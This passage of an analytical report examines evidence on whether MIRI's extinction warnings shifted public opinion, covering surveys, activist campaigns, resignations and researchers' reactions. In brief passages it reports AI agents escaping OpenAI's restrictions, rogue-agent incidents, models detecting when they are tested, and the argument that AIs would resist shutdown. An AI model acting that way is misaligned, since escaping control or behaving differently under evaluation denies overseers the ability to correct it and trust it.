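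After the talk, 54 of the 89 chose the same range as before, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, about a seventh of the way to near-certainty if that means 95%.

### Why the median rose so much

A median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, so it can jump when very few people move. Suppose five people give these estimates:

| | Answers | Median | Mean |
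|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20, 40, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 54 |
| After | 20, 40, 70, 70, 90 | 70 | 58 |

One person changing their mind can raise the median by 20 points and the mean by only four. At Harvard 29 people moved up, but the survey recorded answers in ranges, which made a large jump in the median more likely. The median could only stay where it was or move by a whole range, and the middle ranges are 20 points wide. Kestin and Soares give both averages in their results but only the median in their abstract and conclusion. The mean is a better guide to how much the audience moved, and the count of 29 up, six down and 54 unmoved is better than either average.

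### Who moved most

Newcomers changed their estimates more than people who knew the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the risk before that day.

| Prior familiarity | People | Rose | Fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
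| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence that the talk lowered experts' estimates. There is stronger evidence for the overall pattern, which is that the groups arrived with similar estimates and the people who knew least tended to have the highest ones by the end.

That could mean newcomers were hearing good arguments for the first time, while the others had already taken them into account. It could also mean newcomers deferred to Soares because they had the least basis for questioning him. The measure is also imperfect because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only in the second survey, when someone who had just changed their mind might have been more willing to say they had known little before.

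Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. But listeners who just trusted the speaker would probably feel surer too, so the confidence figures don't show whether people were persuaded by the arguments or deferred to the speaker. Newcomers gained the most confidence, 0.8 of a point after an hour on a subject most of them had heard only a little about.

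Kestin and Soares also highlight that 96% agreed after the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% already agreed, so the net gain was about two people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares compare these results with a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Those comparisons mostly show that this audience was unusually likely to agree even before the talk.

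The same goes for the audience's starting estimate of 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The researchers were not told to assume that companies would go unimpeded, and they typed in a number instead of choosing a range.

### What a before-and-after survey can't show

Self-selection is the most obvious weakness of the Harvard study, but it does little to explain the rise, because the same people answered before and after. It does mean that the result may not apply to people who didn't choose to come, such as a viewer who happens to see Soares on the news.

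Random noise doesn't explain the rise either. Some people will pick a different range the second time out of carelessness or because they were torn between two. If that happens equally in both directions, about six of the 29 people who went up probably did so by chance, since six went down. In the statistical test, a split as lopsided as 29 to six would occur less than once in a thousand tries if upward and downward moves were equally likely.

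The test can't rule out influences that raise people's answers without changing their beliefs. People who hear a man argue that AI will probably kill everyone, and are then asked the same question again, can guess which answer he would like. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and say that anonymous polling reduced but did not remove it. Their being the two people on stage is no reason to think they misreported anything, but it gave the audience more reason to be polite than a stranger's survey would have.

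Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk wasn't convincing them, the 89 who remained would show a larger rise than the whole audience would have.

The usual remedy for most of these problems is a control group, which answers the same questions twice without getting the message. *Just the Facts* (2026) used one to test whether conversations with an AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Among participants who had the conversation, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, or 14.6 points. Some fall was likely anyway, because people chosen for holding an extreme view often give a milder answer when asked again. Belief in the control group fell by only 1.4 points, so the conversation accounts for about 13 of the 14.6 points. The Harvard talk had no control group, so its effect can't be calculated this way.

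Kestin and Soares also have no data on how long the change lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise public awareness of these risks, has cited research on newspaper opinion pieces in which 15–20% of readers changed their opinion and about half of those changes lasted. If a talk works similarly, the 6-point change might shrink to about 3 points. An hour in a room with the speaker may have a more lasting effect than an opinion piece, but that is a guess.

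### Yudkowsky's article and ten short arguments

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested Yudkowsky's TIME article and six other news items about AI. It asked 350 American adults online, 50 for each item, how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after seeing the item. The average answer rose most among those who read Yudkowsky's article. The Observatory reports this rise as "11 percent", but it almost certainly means 11 percentage points, because people answered in percent and the same passage gives other rises in points.

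The 11-point rise is more informative when compared with the effects of the other six items. Television interviews with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus raised the average by about 9 points each. A Fox News video about the White House's response to worries about AI raised it by about 8, as did an article in *The Economist*. The other two items raised it by about 4 each. The average rise for the six was about 7 points, so Yudkowsky's article raised estimates by perhaps 4 points more than typical coverage, and with 50 readers that difference could easily be chance.

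Yudkowsky's readers also didn't show the largest changes on the Observatory's other measures. Concern rose by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 among readers of *The Economist* and by 1.3 among Yudkowsky's readers. Slightly more of the *Economist* readers also ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction. The test gives little reason to think Yudkowsky's near-certainty persuaded people better than milder warnings did, though nothing here suggests it put them off. The Observatory had no control group and measured only short-term effects.

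A poll by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, found much smaller changes. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Respondents estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was "about 1.3%", which most naturally means 1.3 percentage points, since the answers were percentages. If AI Impacts meant a relative rise, it would be about a third of a point from an average of 24%.

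One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which announced a threat to humanity and then argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music. It did worse at raising estimates than most of the real arguments, but not all, and readers rated it the third most compelling. Some readers may have meant that it was a good argument about music. Even so, it should have finished clearly last, because it gave no reason to fear AI.

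Estimates rose most after arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing dangerous tools. They rose less after the arguments closest to MIRI's, which present AIs as a second species or as capable agents with the wrong aims. An argument that AIs are black boxes, which overlaps with the book's chapter on how engineers grow AIs, was among the least effective.

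An appeal to expert opinion did worst. A reader suggested this was because the text gave a 5% chance of extinction as an example of what experts believe. Many participants had started above 5%, so the experts' figure may have lowered their estimates. If so, people were deferring to a number, and a much higher number from a confident speaker might raise their estimates in the same way.

In the first round, each argument came with objections listed underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. After AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates rose slightly overall. Forty people is a small sample, but the result suggests that leaving out objections can make an argument seem stronger than it is. At Harvard, estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections. The difference may be that Soares was there to answer them, while AI Impacts' readers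 saw no replies.

The three studies measured different things, so the gaps between their results don't show directly which message works best.

| Study | Message | What people estimated | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | An hour with Soares | Extinction or severe disempowerment if companies go unimpeded | +6 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Yudkowsky's article | Extinction from AI in the next century | +11 points |
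| AI Impacts | One short argument | Extinction or disempowerment if very advanced AI is developed | +1.3 points |

The answer format also affects survey results. AI Impacts found that people changed their answers more often with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People gave lower estimates when choosing from buttons, two of which were for chances below 5%. The Harvard survey had only one option that low, which may have raised the audience's estimates from the start.

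### Experiments with random assignment

The best-designed test of extinction messages is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), though it did not use MIRI's messages. The paper reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to read five headlines about AI as an existential risk, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in quality of writing.

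The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one step. On a ten-point scale the effect was less certain. Because people were randomly assigned what to read, the effect can't come from differences in who seeks out such headlines or from answering the same question twice.

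Hoes and Gilardi's findings are solid evidence that even brief messages about extinction can shift opinion, but they aren't evidence about doom estimates. A person can become surer that AI could cause a catastrophe without changing their estimate of how likely it is. After their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that their question about whether AI could cause a catastrophe combined several ideas, and they added separate questions on likelihood and impact. All groups remained more worried about present harms than about extinction.

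Campaigners may care more about action than about beliefs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Jobs and children were the most compelling themes and existential risk came last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

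Trippenbach and colleagues think the book's title may fail with most people because reminders of death make them defensive. The Harvard audience showed little sign of this, but people put off by the title would not have gone to the talk. The ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues also shows only which messages people prefer, so a message about extinction could come last and still raise every reader's estimate of doom.

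Voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction often don't treat it as a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI as a top issue. If MIRI persuaded another 10% of the public that extinction was likely, politicians might notice little difference.

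### Opinion was changing anyway

Polls taken months apart are an even worse guide to MIRI's effect than the Harvard survey, because so much else happens in between. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who listed AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% a year later. By December 2025 it was 24%, and in 2026 it was 34%, according to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

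Awareness rose from 15% to 24% between the surveys before and after the book came out. It is unclear how much the book contributed, because awareness had been rising since before MIRI settled on its new strategy, and it rose by another 10 points in the following year. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026 caused the latest rise. It also warns that its measure is rough, because it surveyed 300 people and some answered carelessly.

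The change has differed by political group. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. MIRI had also tried to reach conservatives, for instance through Steve Bannon's show. The conservative figure shows no sign of an effect, though concern may otherwise have fallen.

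Wording also makes a large difference. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports in its headline that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, nearly three times the share who had called extinction likely a few months earlier. The summer's incidents may explain part of the gap. But people can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so a rise in concern needn't mean that anyone's doom estimate has come close to MIRI's.

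### A study that could settle it

A decisive study would recruit people without telling them the subject and randomly assign them to messages. One group would watch Soares make his case. Another would watch a talk of the same length by a researcher who takes the risk seriously but puts it at, say, 10%. A third would watch something unrelated. The Observatory's results suggest that almost any serious coverage raises estimates, so the second group is needed to test whether MIRI's version raises them further. Everyone would give both a conditional and an overall estimate.

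The researchers would then have to survey the same people again months later, as *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) did. Its participants discussed their misconceptions with an AI, had a neutral conversation with one, or read a textbook. They answered the same survey straight afterwards, after ten days and after two months. By the last survey, 20% of the neutral group had dropped out, compared with 11% and 8% of the other two groups. Uneven dropout can bias a comparison between randomly assigned groups, so its researchers checked whether those who left had started with different beliefs, and found no significant difference.

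Such a study would need to be much larger than the one at Harvard. If people's estimates typically differ from the average by about 30 points, researchers would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference between them. If half the effect faded, detecting the remaining 3 points would take nearly 1,600 people in each group. Using each person's earlier answer would reduce these numbers somewhat. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people, so a study of this size is feasible.

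Researchers could also test for deference by giving two more groups the same written argument, attributed to Soares in one group, with his position and bestseller mentioned, and to someone unknown in the other. If estimates rose equally in both groups, the argument itself would account for the rise. If they rose mainly in the group that saw Soares's name, much of the effect would come from his standing.

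## New activists and new recruits

Some people have left university or refused food outside a company's offices because they fear AI. These actions take far more commitment than choosing a higher number in a survey, so these people presumably mean what they say. Most of the activists who drew attention after MIRI's turn to advocacy want some form of pause, but their public demands seldom repeat MIRI's near-certainty of doom, and the authorities they quote often work at AI companies.

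### Several kinds of pause

PauseAI campaigns to halt AGI development until governments regulate it effectively. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles one of its volunteers, Laiba Rehman, who was studying astrophysics at the University of Leicester and learning biology on the side, hoping to extend human life. As she learned more about AI, she grew more convinced that it could wipe out humanity before she grew old. She now believes this could happen within two years, and she has put her degree on hold to campaign against it. That is much sooner than the decade Soares was asked about, but "could" doesn't specify a probability, so she may be more or less pessimistic than he is.

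At one demonstration that PauseAI's British branch photographed, protesters had built a spinning "Wheel of P(doom)" with segments including "Everyone Dies", "AI Dictatorship" and "We're OK". Another protester's sign read "Off Switch Now!", which is also MIRI's name for its smaller request to governments, though the phrase is obvious enough that the protester may not have taken it from MIRI.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation with different leaders. Its founder, Holly Elmore, comes closer to MIRI's wording. In a 2024 documentary, she holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI" (Fortune, 2026). The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published at least eight months later, makes nearly the same claim. Some activists were therefore making this strong claim before the book could have convinced them.

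Stop the AI Race has a narrower demand. It wants the head of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier model development if every other major lab credibly does the same. The writer Robin Sloan marched with the group in San Francisco on 11 July 2026, from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's headquarters. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that a march against AI in general would not have been worth joining, but called this demand impressively elegant.

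The demand is elegant partly because it doesn't depend on a high doom estimate. A chief executive who puts the risk at 5% could make the promise, since the company would have to pause only if its rivals did too. The demand is also much weaker than the halt MIRI wants. It doesn't involve governments, and it doesn't specify how long the pause would last or how anyone would check that the labs had paused.

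Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, is closer to MIRI on policy. Its long-term aim is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. It wants to make AI safeguards a real issue in the 2028 American election, and its principles also cover jobs and who should be responsible for harm caused by AI. A person could support these goals without thinking extinction is likely.

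### The walkout to freeze AI

A wider coalition called a national walkout for 20 October 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner groups, including Stop the AI Race and Humans in Control. It also lists the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United, which all worked on other causes long before this one. The organisers modelled their effort on the nuclear freeze campaign, which brought a million people to Central Park in 1982.

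Under the heading "In their own words", the organisers quote seven people:

- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within the next decade.
- Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic.
- Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who thinks AI "might kill everyone".
- Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.
- Senators Chris Murphy and Bernie Sanders.

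None of the seven works at MIRI. Only Hubinger gives a number, and all the quotations date from a twelve-day period in September 2026. Hubinger's figure is an overall estimate for the next ten years, so it can be compared directly with the "more than 50%" that Soares gave in October for the same period. The organisers of the walkout were asking people to leave work or school on the basis of a minimum one fifth as high as Soares's.

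Quoting Hubinger doesn't show what the organisers believe. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky might still quote Hubinger, because an admission by an Anthropic employee is harder to dismiss than a warning from a lifelong critic. The organisers also accuse AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, harming the climate and spying on communities, so a nurse who walked out may have been thinking mainly about her job.

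### Hunger strikes

In September 2025, the month the book came out, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and delivered a letter asking Amodei to stop developing frontier AI. His strike inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to hold one outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) mentions both in its report on a third strike, which Elliot Callender began outside Anthropic in November 2026.

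*A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender, 22, started posting daily updates about his hunger strike on 23 November. He wants Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and each version gets better at making the next. A second protester joined him for a planned four-day fast, and several people skipped Thanksgiving dinner in solidarity. On 2 December Callender was on the tenth day of his strike.

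He listed eight conditions, any of which would end the strike. Anthropic could meet the first by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, and another by halting all its AI work and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He would also stop if governments ratified a treaty halting AI development, or if California or the federal government used executive powers to halt self-improvement work in the United States. The last four are a breakdown of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours, a decline in his health past limits he has set, a decision that his time would be better spent elsewhere, and a credible new theory of how agents make decisions.

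Several of these conditions closely resemble MIRI's thinking. The warning label would have to explain why AIs with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, one of the main steps in the book's argument. Callender's example of a better use of his time is finding ways to improve human cognition, which Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should do before it attempts alignment. A theory of how agents make decisions is roughly what MIRI's agent foundations researchers were looking for until MIRI lost hope in their work. MIRI was not the only source of any of these ideas, but the combination suggests that Callender has read a good deal by people who share MIRI's views.

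Even so, the label would use the word "might". Anthropic had already warned investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity, and Callender is asking it to give its customers a similar warning. If he wanted the label to describe death as nearly certain, he would be asking the company to adopt an estimate it doesn't hold. He may have chosen the wording based more on what he thought Anthropic could conceivably accept than on what he believes.

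Callender's strike began four days after a larger protest at the same building. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police arrested demonstrators there on 19 November, as Anthropic's shares began trading. Katsuyama (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* that AI researchers were among the protesters. Researchers can check more of the argument than most people, so their presence is slightly better evidence that reasons, and not just reputations, persuaded some of the crowd.

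Most people who fear extinction from AI do nothing as drastic as a hunger strike. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to extreme measures. Some may think extinction is less likely than their language suggests, while others may think it is very likely but doubt that a hunger strike would help.

### Coxon's resignation and the companies' warnings

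The autumn protests have an obvious cause outside MIRI. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained models at Anthropic and before that at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. By the following day the post had over 115 million views, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. MIRI has said that its book interviews reached an audience in the millions, though the two totals aren't equivalent because a post takes seconds to read and an interview can last an hour.

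Coxon was also unusually credible. Many people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI. People who can't evaluate arguments about alignment can understand that he gave up money to talk about extinction, so it is fairly natural for them to defer to him.

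Coxon's argument differs from MIRI's. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. Researchers see the hazards but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and he thought private companies shouldn't make that decision alone. He told Mills that AI models now detect when people are testing them, and called the word "doom" "kind of silly". His argument holds at a doom estimate of 10%, since few people would let a company take that chance with everyone's lives.

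Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He gave his estimate of more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. MIRI has made the same complaint about the whole field for years, but it would have struggled to get that admission into the news without someone in Hubinger's position making it.

Rehman helped organise an emergency protest in response to Coxon's resignation. Within a week of resigning, Coxon was due to appear at an event with Sanders and Steve Bannon, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The walkout's organisers quoted Coxon and four other people from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without him, the walkout would probably have been smaller or relied on other grievances.

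Coxon can't have caused the activism that came before September 2026, including the first hunger strikes, the founding of Humans in Control and the July march. The AI agents that escaped OpenAI's restrictions from May onwards can't have caused the activism of 2025 either. The most likely causes of the earlier protests are the rapid progress of AI, the extinction statement that the heads of the labs signed in 2023, and campaigning by MIRI and similar groups. MIRI may also have contributed indirectly to the autumn protests, if people took Coxon more seriously because they had already heard its argument. Testing that would require asking the protesters what they had read before September.

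### The march that MIRI wants

MIRI's communications team decided in 2024 not to organise protests, but MIRI now asks people to join one. The book's website has a page where visitors can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The march will take place only if 100,000 people pledge.

The page's designer argued in *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* that it isn't obvious that small protests achieve anything or are worth the effort, but that a march of 100,000 people in the capital would be different. The condition also protects people who sign up from ending up in an embarrassingly small crowd. By one count in 2026, a little over 1,000 people had pledged, about 1% of the target.

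The *March to Stop Superintelligence* page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies may discourage some potential marchers. It gives the reason for marching in the book's words, as a belief that everyone on Earth will die, and adds that this is no exaggeration. One reader pledged despite disagreeing with the book, but suspected that the page would put off many others who opposed building superintelligence. Stop the AI Race avoids this problem by asking marchers to agree only with its demand.

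MIRI uses milder language on its own website, where it tells potential volunteers that the race to superintelligence is "likely to end in human extinction" and asks them to press their representatives for an international pause. It then links to the march, and volunteers who follow the link will read a much stronger claim.

MIRI has far more money than most of the groups that do organise protests. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that grassroots groups are badly underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety and that extra money would make a difference within weeks. Gates founded one of these groups and so has a stake in their funding, but their small size is consistent with the claim. An organiser of PauseAI's British branch estimated that about 20 volunteers gave it more than three hours a month and that perhaps 100 would reliably turn up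 when asked.

### A supporter of a pause who is less sure of doom

MIRI's policy can appeal to someone who doesn't share its confidence. One donor explained their giving on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. In late 2025 they put the chance of doom at around 50% and wanted a global ban on superintelligence until someone could prove it safe. They agreed with the direction of almost everything MIRI had written about misaligned AI, but were less sure of it.

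The donor didn't expect a ban to happen. They called it a bad plan that was less bad than the others, because they also doubted that milder regulations or alignment research would prevent extinction. Bourgon had defended MIRI's turn to policy in nearly the same way. The donor also thought a pause would be useful even if alignment turned out to be easy. An AI that obeyed its makers could still cause disasters, such as by helping someone seize power or by entrenching cruelty to animals, and a pause would give people time to deal with those problems.

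According to the donor, nobody had yet made a great case that a pause is the best option for someone whose doom estimate is below 95%. This gap matters because nearly everyone MIRI needs to persuade is below 95%. PauseAI US, the donor's favourite charity that year, would probably benefit more from such an argument than from another statement of why doom is nearly certain.

The donor's case is weaker evidence that MIRI's campaign persuaded anyone. MIRI was already the donor's second choice for donations in 2015, so they had known its arguments for a decade before the book.

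### Violence, and who answers for it

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that gunfire hit the house within three days. Nobody was hurt in the first attack. Prosecutors charged a man with attempted murder over it, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), and authorities said that hatred of AI had motivated it. Fear of extinction is only one of many grievances that can lead to hatred of AI.

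The suspect had a connection to people who fear extinction from AI. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned all violence and disclosed that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and none of his messages explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as ambiguous. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he posted under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

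Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, partly blamed Yudkowsky. She told Fortune that when prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent, no one should be surprised if someone is driven to an extreme act. She accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but accused her of "raising the stakes about doom". Elmore said that her organisation vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that nobody associates it with extreme views.

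Weiss-Blatt's explanation is plausible, but one case can't confirm it. The suspect joined PauseAI's server more than a year before the book came out, and being there doesn't show whether he got his views from Yudkowsky or someone else. Millions of people have heard the argument without attacking anybody. Still, a listener who thinks everyone is about to die may feel that ordinary limits no longer apply. A person quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and so wanted the community to keep working to prevent radicalisation.

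MIRI asks its supporters to act lawfully, such as by writing to representatives and marching. The airstrikes Yudkowsky defended in his TIME article were for governments to carry out. His wider argument also gives a would-be attacker little reason to act. If other developers would soon catch up with the leading one, as he expected, harming one company or its chief executive would barely reduce the danger, and only a halt that bound everyone would help.

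Others who take the risk of extinction seriously condemned the attack without qualification. In Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called it despicable and indefensible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, wrote that such violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that nothing does a cause more harm. Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". If he meant more than tone, MIRI could hardly do that while still saying that everyone will die.

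### From alignment researchers to governance fellows

When MIRI changed its strategy, it also changed whom it wanted to hire. For years it had looked for people with rare mathematical talent who might solve alignment. In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work as independent researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided that a separation made more sense.

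Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its pivot and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The decision process, and then the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year, and he hadn't yet found funding. A new network later applied for grants on behalf of several former members of the team, but received relatively little.

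A reader of MIRI's announcement was puzzled that an organisation campaigning for a pause would drop research that a pause was meant to make time for. Even if MIRI hoped to leave alignment to people with enhanced minds, the reader added, it would presumably want to give them as much earlier work as possible. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and thought the team's work did more good than harm, but that its leaders weren't hopeful enough about the work to keep supporting it themselves. The employee explained how MIRI ranked its options but didn't really answer the point about handing work on. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team concluded that the researchers would be better off on their own, where they could set their own agenda.

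MIRI now seeks people with quite different skills. In early 2026 it planned to run an eight-week research fellowship in technical governance, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* advertised. Fellows would get $1,200 a week and spend the first week in Berkeley, after which they could work remotely. Typical subjects include designing chips with cryptographic off switches and finding out which laws would let governments monitor AI training.

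A fellow can do this work well without sharing MIRI's doom estimate, because whether a chip can be switched off remotely doesn't depend on how likely doom is. The fellowship could therefore bring in people who put the risk at 10% and want governments to have the option of stopping AI development, and expose them to MIRI's view for two months. It was advertised on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with close ties to the LessWrong community, so many who saw the advertisement had probably come across Yudkowsky's arguments long before.

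### Whether MIRI's pessimism discouraged researchers

Some people in the field feared that MIRI was driving away the researchers it had once tried to attract. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity shouldn't be attempting alignment at its present level of ability, and a gifted student who believed them would have little reason to start working on it.

The reader of MIRI's 2024 update who had compared alignment research to the search for the ether also described this worry. The reader thought alignment might be solvable within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and that the best way to speed it up was for more people to develop their own ideas independently. They saw a growing push toward policy and existing research programmes, and didn't want a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" to make people less likely to try something so difficult. Scientists with original ideas often seem to be getting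 nowhere until the idea works, so they may be especially easy to discourage.

Another reader replied that MIRI was right to describe the situation as it saw it. The reader added that if alignment turned out to be easier than MIRI had said, people should trust MIRI less on other subjects and give more credit to the organisations that had judged it correctly. A MIRI employee had already drafted almost the same answer. The update itself said it was a mistake to give up, and also to pile up optimistic assumptions and live mentally in a world that isn't real.

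This defence of MIRI's honesty is hard to fault. An organisation that hid its pessimism to keep up recruitment would be asking young people to spend their careers on work it expected to fail. The critic described a fear but didn't point to anyone who had quit. Counting those people would be difficult, because someone who never enters a field leaves little trace. The same warnings may also have drawn others in.

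The reply does less to address the harm MIRI could do if it is wrong. The people it discourages lose little by doing something else if MIRI is right about alignment, but if it is wrong, they may be the people who would have made the breakthrough. Others can lower their opinion of MIRI once the mistake becomes clear, but by then a student who believed it will have spent those years on other work.

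## How other safety researchers judged the effect on the field

Many safety researchers welcomed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* even though they thought Yudkowsky and Soares were too sure of doom. Others feared that so much certainty would discourage useful work, or discredit everyone who wants to slow AI down. Several well-known researchers gave alarming estimates in 2026, but they mostly cited rapid AI progress, and there is little sign that they took their figures from MIRI.

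### Support from people with lower estimates

Shortly after the book came out in September 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected responses in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, agreed with about 90% of it. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave it five stars despite seeing significant holes in its central argument. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, found its claims overconfident and worried about the costs of a shutdown, but still called it "a much-needed missing piece" because he thought people weren't yet paranoid enough about AI. Buck Shlegeris, who had disputed much of MIRI's reasoning, considered the first two parts the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience, but would tell readers to skip the third, which proposes a halt to AI development.

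Mowshowitz also praised the book highly, but he called its authors overconfident and didn't endorse everything they asked for. Approval from these reviewers means more than approval from MIRI's allies, since they could easily have attacked a book whose main conclusion they don't accept. But they had no data on whether the book changed anyone's mind, so they were guessing at its effect on other readers. Someone good at alignment research may also be a poor judge of what persuades a voter.

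The main argument for the book's usefulness was that a dramatic claim opens a discussion in which people can make more moderate ones. Mowshowitz, drawing on a long defence of the book by the LessWrong writer Raymond Arnold, argued that anyone who thinks the title is wrong can say so and explain what they believe instead. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% would once have sounded extreme to most audiences, but now sounds cautious next to Yudkowsky.

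This seems plausible. It fits the October 2026 walkout, whose organisers quoted a researcher who puts the chance of doom at 10% and quoted nobody from MIRI, though they might have quoted him anyway. The argument also assumes that audiences will notice the difference between the two positions, and some may see both camps only as "people who think AI will kill us".

The writer Aella was more impatient with the reviewers. She compared them to scientists who respond to a colleague's public warning about an approaching asteroid by complaining that it is 20% slower than claimed. Mowshowitz noted that she was a biased source. Her comparison works well for critics like Shlegeris, who agree that the danger is serious, but less well for those who think the asteroid will probably miss, because they dispute the main thing people need to know.

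A blogger writing as Nomads Vagabonds accepted the book's first two parts but strongly opposed its policy requests. The blogger argued that people who believe an apocalypse is coming should compromise and ask only for things within the Overton window, since even a 1% reduction in risk is worth having. Mowshowitz called this a math problem and replied that the argument holds only if the modest measures would help much.

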